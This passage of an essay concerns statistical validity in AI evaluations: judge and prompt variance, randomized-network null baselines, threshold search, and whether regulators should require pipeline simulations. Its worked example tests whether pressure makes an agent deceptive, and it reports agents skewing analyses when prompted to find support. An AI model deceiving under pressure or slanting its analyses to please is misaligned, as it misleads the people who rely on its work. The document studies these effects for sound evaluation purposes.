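The last row assumes that a third of the variance between tasks is specific to each condition. Shuffling labels within tasks can simulate only the case in the second row, because it treats the two conditions as interchangeable on every task. If the laboratory claims that pressure has an effect on average across this kind of task, it needs simulated scores or a test that treats each task as one observation.

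### Variation between judges and prompts

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, describes every score as the sum of effects of the item, the prompt wording, the judge, combinations of these, and noise between reruns. In simplified form, the variance of an average score over N items, V prompt wordings, M judges and R reruns is

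items/N + prompts/V + judges/M + (items × judges)/(NM) + (prompts × judges)/(VM) + reruns/(NVMR)

where each name stands for the variance due to that source, and "items × judges" means disagreement between judges about particular items. More items reduce only the terms that contain N. An evaluation with one judge and one prompt therefore keeps the full error from both, however many items it has.

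Messing estimated these components for 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, graded by three judges. Differences in the judges' overall strictness made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Disagreement about particular items added 16.7%, and differences in how the judges reacted to the prompt wording added 12.4%. The overall effect of the wording and the noise between reruns each contributed less than 0.5%. By these figures, at least 56% of the variance would remain even with an unlimited number of items.

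Ignoring these components makes a confidence interval too narrow, and the problem gets worse as the sample grows. In Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two answers. On its data, with 2,000 matches, nominal 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time. A test based on such an interval would reject the true value 22% of the time instead of 5%.

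Judge variation matters most when the laboratory compares a score with a fixed capability threshold, because a judge's general strictness cancels out when one condition's score is subtracted from another's. The simulation should draw a new judge and prompt for each run if the claim is meant to apply to other judges and prompts, and keep them fixed if the claim is only about the ones the laboratory used. Messing's intervals allow for new judges, so they are too wide for a claim about a fixed panel, where they cover the true value 99% to 100% of the time.

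Three judges provide very little information about how much judges vary in general. Even if they were a random sample from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between judges would run from about half to six times the estimate. The laboratory should therefore simulate several values for the judge variance, including some well above its estimate.

Two sets of runs with the same tasks, prompt and judge differ only by rerun noise. The published intervals on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, also count only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. For 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, these intervals don't overlap. When Messing also allowed for variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

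Judge and prompt noise also increases the gain from selection. Messing considered a developer who submits 27 variants of a model to Chatbot Arena and publishes only the best score. Using 4,676 matches, Messing estimated that noise alone would add about 56 points to the published rating with one judge and one prompt, and 32 points if scores were averaged over three judges and five prompts. A simulation that starts from the published variant does not include any of this gain.

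### Measuring the error rate and correcting the p-value

The share of null runs that report an effect estimates the procedure's false positive rate, but it doesn't give a valid p-value for a particular result. To get one, the laboratory ranks the p-value from its real evaluation among those from the null runs, as in the double bootstrap. The corrected p-value is exact if the real evaluation and the null runs are exchangeable when there is no effect. Otherwise, its accuracy depends on how closely the null data resemble real data with no effect.

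The laboratory needs separate null runs to correct the significance cut-off and to check it. If it sets the new cut-off at the value below which 5% of the null p-values fall, about 5% of those runs will be significant by construction. The second batch of null runs should preferably come from a different source of null data, because a pipeline corrected using permuted labels might have the right false positive rate on further permuted data and still have the wrong rate when comparing two sets of runs of the same model.

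A high measured false positive rate can also be a reason to change the evaluation. If a filter produces false positives in nearly every null run, a correction makes the test valid but leaves it with very little power, because strong results are common even without an effect. Using separate data for the filter is better.

### Randomized networks as null data

In 2009, researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain. They found apparently significant brain activity because they had deliberately not corrected for testing many locations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to methods for explaining what happens inside neural networks. Several of these methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

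The paper's appendix turns this into a Monte Carlo test. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, then ranks the trained network's score among theirs. The experiments use probes on the networks' internal activations, with 100 random networks for each of three tasks:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on BERT, an older language model, predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative, using 1,000 sentences. Every layer did much better than random guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the same layer in the random networks.
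- **Parts of speech.** Probes predicted the grammatical role of each word in 500 sentences. Only the middle layers of BERT were significantly better than the random networks.
- **Geography.** Probes on the language model Pythia-160m predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The random networks kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, and randomized the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. The random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers increased it slightly, so the final layers were clearly better than the random ones.

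The comparison with random networks measures what BERT's trained layers add. Much of the information about sentiment and grammar is already present in the words, and random layers preserve it, so these results don't show that BERT lacks that information.

Choosing the best layer is also a search. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099, but a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers requires a p-value of at most 0.0042. A researcher would need at least 239 random networks for any single layer to pass. Recording the best layer's score in each random network and comparing the trained network's best score with those is more efficient. The scores may need to be standardized first, since some layers score higher even with random weights.

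A significant result shows that the trained network differs from random ones. It might differ because it learned the property, or because training changed its activations in some other way that makes them easier to read. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore also suggests other null models, such as partially trained networks or networks with only one block randomized, and recommends that researchers report which one they used. Several of these need no retraining and take little more computation than running the network once.

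### Testing a statistics package from end to end

Arawjo tested evalstats, the package for small evaluations, in a similar way, because methods that work separately can fail when combined. The test used simulated scores with known properties, and the package selected all its methods automatically. The simulation covered 7,176 combinations of conditions, each repeated 100 times, with 15 to 1,000 items, 2 to 10 systems, and pass/fail, continuous or five-point scores. On average, confidence intervals had close to their nominal coverage and false positive rates were controlled, with and without the correction for judge errors.

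With 100 repetitions, the standard error for a single combination is 2.2 percentage points, so the simulation is much better evidence about averages across combinations than about any one of them. It also starts from a finished table of scores. Choosing items, tuning prompts and building the judge all happen earlier, so a laboratory that tried several versions of any of these can't rely on this result for its own false positive rate.

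The worst-case false positive rate needs careful reading because it is the highest of many noisy estimates. In separate simulations, Arawjo ran each of nine judge-corrected tests on 2,046 null scenarios, with 200 repetitions per scenario. The highest false positive rate in any scenario was between 10.0% and 12.5%, depending on the test. The highest of 2,046 such estimates would typically be about 11% even if the actual rate were exactly the nominal 5% in every scenario.

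When the human labels were not a random sample, the corrected Friedman test, which compares rankings of several conditions, had an average false positive rate of 6.1%, but the rate reached 59% in the worst scenario. Chance can't explain these results, and a laboratory that reported only the average would have missed the failure.

Arawjo also constructed null data from real grades. Different judges graded the same items, and the analysis treated each judge's grades as a separate condition, so there was no true difference between conditions. On average, ordinary tests on the judges' grades rejected the null hypothesis 57% to 97% of the time, and the corrected tests rejected it 4.3% to 5.9% of the time. This test is harsher than most real evaluations, which use the same judge in every condition, but it checks the correction against errors that real judges make.

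### A margin chosen from control results

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used two kinds of null data to test whether probes can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in 25 language models. For the first, they trained null probes on the same kind of sentences with shuffled labels. They trained the real and null probes 100 times each on random selections of usually 1,600 sentences, and compared the two sets of accuracies with a t-test. They counted a probe as successful if the difference was significant and its average accuracy was at least 5% above that of the null probes.

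The second kind of null data came from the word just before a sentence becomes ungrammatical. At that point neither version of the sentence contains an error, so a probe should detect nothing. The results there ranged from −2.62% to 1.65%, and Li and Kim chose the 5% margin as a conservative limit.

The margin matters because the t-test gives significant results too often. Two random selections of 1,600 sentences from a dataset of 2,000 share 1,280 sentences on average, so the 100 accuracies are not independent, and repeating the selection inflates their significance, as it does in cross-validation.

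Choosing the margin after seeing the control results is reasonable, since those results contain no effect that the choice could exaggerate. But the control region then can't be an independent check. Li and Kim report that no model was sensitive to grammar in that region, but this is expected when the margin is three times the highest control value. They could have set the margin on half of the control datasets and checked it on the other half.

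This problem hardly affects the paper's main result for the larger models. On Llama-3.1-8B, 94% of the probes at the end of the sentence succeeded, far more than a somewhat different margin could explain. On Pythia-14m, the smallest model, 8% did, so the choice of margin could matter there.

### An example from fitted steps to reported result

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether pressure makes an agent more deceptive. It writes three versions of a pressure prompt, each with a neutral version of the same length. It runs the agent once without pressure on each task in a large collection and drops the tasks on which a judge finds deception. It doesn't use these screening runs again. It then assigns 1,200 of the remaining tasks at random to the six prompts, 200 to each, and runs the agent once on each.

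A detector scores the transcripts, and the laboratory tries every threshold for each pressure prompt. It reports the prompt and threshold with the largest difference in flag rates between pressured and neutral transcripts. This is the second prompt, at a threshold where the detector flags 114 of 200 pressured transcripts and 87 of 200 neutral ones, a difference of 13.5 percentage points. An ordinary one-sided test gives p = 0.0035.

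A list of the evaluation's steps shows which ones to simulate. The laboratory filtered the tasks, chose one of three prompts and chose a threshold. It fixed the number of transcripts in advance, so there is no stopping rule to simulate. The filter used separate runs and came before the random assignment, so it can't create a difference between the groups.

The null hypothesis is that, for each of the three prompts, the detector's scores have the same distribution with and without pressure. Every transcript comes from a different task, so the laboratory can freely shuffle the labels "pressured" and "neutral" among each prompt's 400 transcripts. It makes 9,999 shuffled datasets and repeats the search over thresholds and prompts on each.

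Running the whole evaluation on data with no effect measures its false positive rate. As with Youden's J, searching over thresholds for one prompt raises the ordinary test's false positive rate to at least 26%. With three prompts, it is at least 1 − 0.74³, or about 59%.

About 7.6% of the shuffled datasets have a largest difference of at least 13.5 points, so the corrected p-value is 0.076. If the laboratory had repeated only the search over thresholds, it would have got 0.026 and reported a significant effect. With both searches included, a difference must be at least 14.5 points to be significant at the 5% level.

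To measure the test's power, the laboratory plants transcripts with known deception in the pressured group of one prompt. When these create a true difference of 20 points at the best threshold, the corrected test detects it at least 87% of the time. For a difference of 15 points, that lower bound drops to about 56%. The evaluation therefore can't rule out a moderate effect.

The shuffles test whether the detector's scores differ between the two conditions, but the laboratory wants to know whether deception does. If talk of deadlines raised the scores of honest transcripts by a tenth of a standard deviation, the true difference in flag rates could be 4 percentage points without any additional deception. Shuffling can't distinguish this from a real increase in deception. To make a claim about deception, the laboratory needs human grades for a random sample of transcripts from both conditions.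 Otherwise, it has to limit its claim to the detector's scores.

The laboratory could report: "The largest difference in detector flag rates across three prompts and all thresholds was 13.5 percentage points (p = 0.076, from 9,999 shuffles, each repeating the choice of prompt and threshold). The test had at least 87% power for a difference of 20 points with one prompt." It can then collect fresh transcripts with the second prompt and its threshold fixed. With 400 transcripts per condition, an ordinary one-sided test would detect a true difference of 10 points about 88% of the time.

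## Whether AI evaluations should have to pass a pipeline simulation

When the laboratory in the pressure example simulated its whole evaluation, its p-value rose from 0.0035 to 0.076, and an apparent finding became an inconclusive result. A regulator or a journal could demand such a simulation for every reported result. The case for a requirement has four premises:

1. Evaluators fit thresholds and baselines on the data they evaluate.
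2. The resulting error can go in either direction, and it is hard to predict when an evaluation has several fitted steps.
3. A pipeline-level simulation measures the error.
4. Simulating scores costs little compared with running the models that produce them.

If all four premises are true, an evaluator gains very little by skipping the simulation and leaves the false positive rate unknown. But each premise is true of only some evaluations.

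### How common the problem is

Researchers have set detector thresholds on the sessions they were testing, picked the cut-off with the highest Youden's J, and searched 5,000 dates for a bend in a trend. These cases show that the practice occurs in published work, but not how often.

A better-known figure is Arawjo's statement that only 16% of over 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. The number matches one in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), for which Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that 16.0%, or about 71 articles, "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results".

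This figure is narrower than "any statistics", since an article could report the spread of its scores without using it to compare models. It is also somewhat rough, because only 46 articles were coded by two reviewers, and the reviewers' agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 across all the questions in the review. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, adds that the figure does not mean all reported differences between models are noise.

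The 16% is weaker support for a simulation requirement than it looks. A fitted threshold can distort a p-value only if somebody computes one, and at most 71 of these articles did. The others need an interval or a test before they need a simulation. When two models are equally good, one will nearly always score higher, so it is clear without a simulation that an evaluator who simply calls the higher scorer better has a false positive rate of nearly 100%.

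Safety benchmarks have similar gaps. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them. Of these, 166 (79%) used a pass/fail rate as their main or only measure, typically without a confidence interval.

### When two selections interact

Suppose a developer tries ten prompts on a new model and compares the best score with the best score of an old model. Both models and all the prompts are equally good, the scores are independent, and the developer uses an ordinary one-sided two-sample test at the 5% level. The actual level depends on how many prompts the developer tried on the old model:

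| Prompts tried on the old model | Actual level |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 4.3% |
| 10 | 0.3% |

With three prompts, the two selection effects nearly cancel, so the test happens to be about right. A reader who doesn't know the number of prompts can't tell whether the test is liberal or conservative.

The table took only a short calculation because the example has two selection steps and independent scores. Real evaluations also have judges, filters and shared questions, which make the calculation harder. Drug regulators have met the same difficulty in adaptive trials, where the design changes partway through according to a plan. The FDA, the US drug regulator, notes in its 2019 guidance that changing the sample size after seeing an interim result can more than double the false positive rate of an ordinary test. When a trial combines several kinds of change, the FDA considers the rate particularly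 difficult to estimate and expects simulations will often be critical.

### What a simulation can measure

A simulation measures the false positive rate only under the conditions the evaluator simulates, and the null model may be wrong. The FDA gives the example of a cancer trial that compares two-year death rates between a drug and a placebo. Under the null hypothesis, the two rates are equal but could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. If doctors are confident that at least 75% of untreated patients will die, the drug company might simulate rates of 75, 80, 85, 90, 95 and 99%. A false positive rate below the nominal level at all six could be sufficient evidence that the trial design controls false positives. But if 50% of the placebo group then die, the company has to run more simulations.

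Similarly, a laboratory that simulated AI judges with false positive rates between 2% and 8% would have to run the simulation again if its own judge's rate, measured against human labels, was 15%.

*E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials*, a draft international guideline that the FDA published in 2025, covers the same kind of trial. According to the draft, nobody can simulate every combination of nuisance parameters, even for the simplest design, so trials that depend on simulation carry extra uncertainty and need extra justification.

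Failing a pipeline simulation is usually more informative than passing one. An evaluation that produces false positives 30% of the time under one plausible set of conditions has a problem, even if it does well under others. Passing shows only that the false positive rate was acceptable under the conditions someone thought to simulate.

A pass mark also depends on the number of runs. The FDA suggests that 100,000 per scenario is enough in most cases, which estimates the false positive rate to within about 0.1 percentage points. Fewer runs can be enough if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that rate is below the nominal level. For a 5% test and 1,000 runs, that means at most 36 false positives. An evaluation with a true false positive rate of 3% would pass about 88% of the time, but one with a rate of exactly 5% would nearly always fail. A strict pass mark with few runs therefore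 pushes evaluators towards conservative tests, which can be harmful in safety work.

### The cost of running the models again

Repeating an analysis takes little compute once the scores exist. Arawjo ran a complete statistics package 717,600 times to check it. Repeating the steps that produce the scores can be expensive. The pressure evaluation used 1,200 transcripts after screening, so 1,000 null runs with new transcripts would need 1.2 million. At an assumed ten cents per transcript, those runs would cost $120,000, and 100,000 runs would cost $12 million. If the evaluator also fine-tunes the model, for example to stop it refusing before a capability test, every null run needs its own fine-tuned model.

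Drug companies simulate patients from a statistical model instead of running 100,000 placebo trials. An AI laboratory can simulate scores in the same way, then add a few complete null runs to catch gross faults. The premise that simulation is affordable is true for this compromise, but not for a rule that requires new outputs from the AI model in every run.

Evaluators would also have to justify the simulation. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports a similar complaint about the draft guideline for drug trials. Companies and industry groups praised the draft overall, but argued that justifying an adaptive design takes more effort than justifying an ordinary one. Some extra effort seems fair to us, since an evaluator can avoid it by choosing a simpler design.

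### Choices that nobody wrote as code

A simulation can't repeat a decision that a researcher made by judgement and never wrote down. Such decisions can change whether a result is significant. In a 2018 study, 29 teams analysed the same data to find out whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated this kind of study with AI agents. Each agent got a dataset, a hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and chose how to clean the data, which variables to control for and which model to fit. The agents, which used four language models, ran 4,946 analyses on three datasets. A separate AI auditor read the record of every run and accepted 3,303 as valid.

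Agents given the same data often reached opposite conclusions, and their instructions shifted the results. Depending on the dataset, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when the prompt openly encouraged agents to hunt for supporting results than when it described the hypothesis as implausible. The auditor rejected more than half of the analyses from agents told to look for support, compared with just over a fifth of the rest, but excluding the rejected analyses narrowed the gap without closing it. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible had a modest effect.

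These results strengthen the objection but also suggest a partial answer. Bertran and colleagues used real data, so they measured disagreement, not false positives. A laboratory could estimate the false positive rate of the same kind of agent, under a particular set of instructions, by giving it datasets with shuffled labels and counting how often it reports an effect. Bertran and colleagues limited each run to an hour, so 1,000 runs would take at most 1,000 hours of agent time. The rate might not apply to human analysts, who may make different choices, as Bertran and colleagues acknowledge.

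Writing down the choices also helps. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one of the 29 human teams, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. The choices the team had left undocumented didn't change the conclusion. This test covered only one team's method, but it is easy to repeat.

Collecting fresh data is often simpler. In the pressure example, the follow-up test with a fixed prompt and threshold needs 800 new transcripts, compared with 1.2 million for a full set of null runs, and it is valid no matter how the laboratory made its earlier choices. A requirement that ruled out this alternative would make evaluations worse. But fresh data aren't always available. Experts may have written only a few dozen tasks for a rare and dangerous skill, and nobody can collect a second history of AI progress to check a bend in the trend.

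### Why the direction of the null hypothesis matters

Whether a false positive is the dangerous error depends on what the null hypothesis claims.

| Null hypothesis | Meaning of a rejection | A liberal test | A conservative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has no dangerous capability | The evaluator reports a danger | Raises false alarms | Misses real dangers |
| The failure rate is at or above the limit | The evaluator certifies the model | Certifies unsafe models | Holds back safe models |

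Suppose a model is allowed to fail on at most 1% of transcripts. A developer tests it on 100 transcripts, taking "the failure rate is at most 1%" as the null hypothesis. At the 5% level, the test rejects that hypothesis only if there are four or more failures. A model that fails 3% of the time has fewer than four failures in 65% of such tests, and the developer can then truthfully report no significant evidence that the model exceeds the limit.

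Another developer reverses the null hypothesis, so that the model counts as unsafe until the data show otherwise. A sample of 100 transcripts can then never be enough to certify a model, because a model exactly at the limit has no failures in 37% of such samples. Certification takes at least 299 transcripts, with no failures allowed at that minimum. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes with 299 transcripts 74% of the time. Reversing the null hypothesis therefore makes a small sample a disadvantage for the developer instead of an advantage.

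Feng and colleagues use the reversed null hypothesis for certification and consider both kinds of error. A false positive could lead to deploying an unsafe model, while a false negative would withhold a safe and useful one. An evaluator can also reverse the null hypothesis for capabilities, by assuming that the model has reached the threshold and asking for evidence that it hasn't.

The direction also changes what counts as null data. For certification, the laboratory has to plant failures at exactly the limit and count how often the evaluation still certifies the model. Transcripts without any failures would be the wrong choice, because a model that produces them should pass. Planting failures at the limit would expose a search across configurations for the cleanest result. If five configurations of a model all fail 1% of the time, and the developer tests each on 299 transcripts, at least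 one will have no failures about 22% of the time.

A statistical method that is valid for showing that a new treatment is better may not be valid for showing that it isn't much worse than an existing one. Most drug trials are designed to show the first, and non-inferiority trials the second. Companies sometimes adjust the sample size partway through a trial, using an estimate of how much patients vary. According to the FDA draft, the usual analysis may still be valid after this adjustment in a superiority trial, but can produce too many false positives in a non-inferiority trial. An AI evaluator should therefore simulate the test for the kind of claim being made, whether "better" or "not much worse", and report power alongside the false positive rate.

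### Drug trials as a model for a rule

The FDA's 2019 guidance is non-binding, but it gives a good idea of what a workable rule could include. Before the trial starts, the company describes which features of the design may change, when, and by what rule. If simulations are its main evidence about error rates, it also submits a report with:

- the conditions it simulated, and why they are adequate
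- the number of runs for each, and why it is enough
- the estimated error rates
- a few example trials with different outcomes
- commented code, including the random seeds, so that reviewers can check the results.

The FDA lets companies submit a mathematical proof or cite the literature instead of running simulations, and for many designs that only allow early stopping, standard theory already gives the false positive rate. The draft guideline adds that companies should compare their design with a simpler one whose behaviour is well understood. The FDA still lists the 2019 guidance as final and marks the newer draft "Not for implementation". The International Council for Harmonisation, which is preparing the draft, adopted a different guideline at its latest meeting, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*. The council meets again in November 2026.

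Applying these rules to AI would be difficult for two reasons. Reviewing simulations takes time and expertise, and the FDA warns that it may struggle to assess complex designs under short deadlines. More importantly, an AI developer can usually repeat an evaluation with different settings in a few days, which a drug company can't do with a trial. If developers could choose the pipeline after seeing the model's scores, they could try several that each pass the simulation and report the most favourable result. A rule for AI would have to make developers choose the pipeline before seeing the scores, or include the choice between pipelines in the simulation.

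### Current guidance on AI evaluation

Existing proposals for AI evaluations are less demanding. According to Arawjo, proposed guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommend confidence intervals, and "error mitigation" when a language model acts as the judge. Arawjo complains that such recommendations often leave evaluators to find suitable methods themselves. An evaluator could follow both recommendations as he describes them and still not know how often the whole evaluation gives a false positive.

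Researchers have proposed other standards. Arawjo wants corrections for judge errors to become an expectation in published work. Bertran and colleagues want every AI-generated analysis to come with the results of reasonable alternative analyses and the exact prompts. Both proposals would make an evaluation easier to check, but neither would require researchers to report its measured false positive rate.

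### A correct test of the wrong thing

An evaluation can have the right false positive rate and still measure the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues found that 47.8% of the benchmarks that defined what they measure used a contested definition. Only 53.4% of all the articles they reviewed gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of safety benchmarks cover only risks their designers defined in advance.

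Even a perfectly calibrated test of refusal rates can be a poor guide to harm, because it doesn't measure how often users make harmful requests. Yu and colleagues estimate how often users would get a harmful answer by multiplying the share of harmful requests a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. Self-harm accounted for 0.05% of real conversations and sexual content for 5.93%. The formula gives an exposure of about 0.001% for self-harm and 0.9% for sexual content, which is roughly 800 times as high. (Their table lists 0.12% for sexual content, which doesn't match their formula.)

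This limits what a pass can mean, though false positives still matter. If a developer advertises that its evaluation passed a simulation, readers may take this as evidence that the model is safe, so the developer should state exactly what the simulation tested.

### When to require a simulation

Requiring a simulation makes the most sense when a decision to release or restrict a model depends on the result, several steps use the same data, and neither theory nor fresh data can settle the error rate. An example is a safety certificate for which the developer tuned the judge, the threshold and the prompts on the same few hundred expert-written tasks. The developer should fix the pipeline before scoring the model, run simulations with the true failure rate set at the limit and well below it, and give the code to someone independent. We think developers should have to report the measured error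 rates rather than meet a single pass mark, because the acceptable balance between missed dangers and false alarms varies by case.

Simulation should be optional if another method already controls the error, such as a fixed threshold on fresh tasks or a permutation test that repeats every choice the evaluator made. It should also be optional for exploratory work inside a laboratory, where a false lead results only in a follow-up experiment. The FDA likewise expects less statistical rigour from exploratory trials than from those meant to show that a drug works.

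A pipeline simulation does not help with some evaluations. It is unnecessary if the effect is far larger than any search could produce by chance, as with the strongest detector of AI-written text. If nobody can reconstruct the choices behind a result, the simulation would measure the false-positive rate of a different evaluation. A simulation also cannot show whether the questions measure deception, so if that is in doubt, the laboratory needs better questions.
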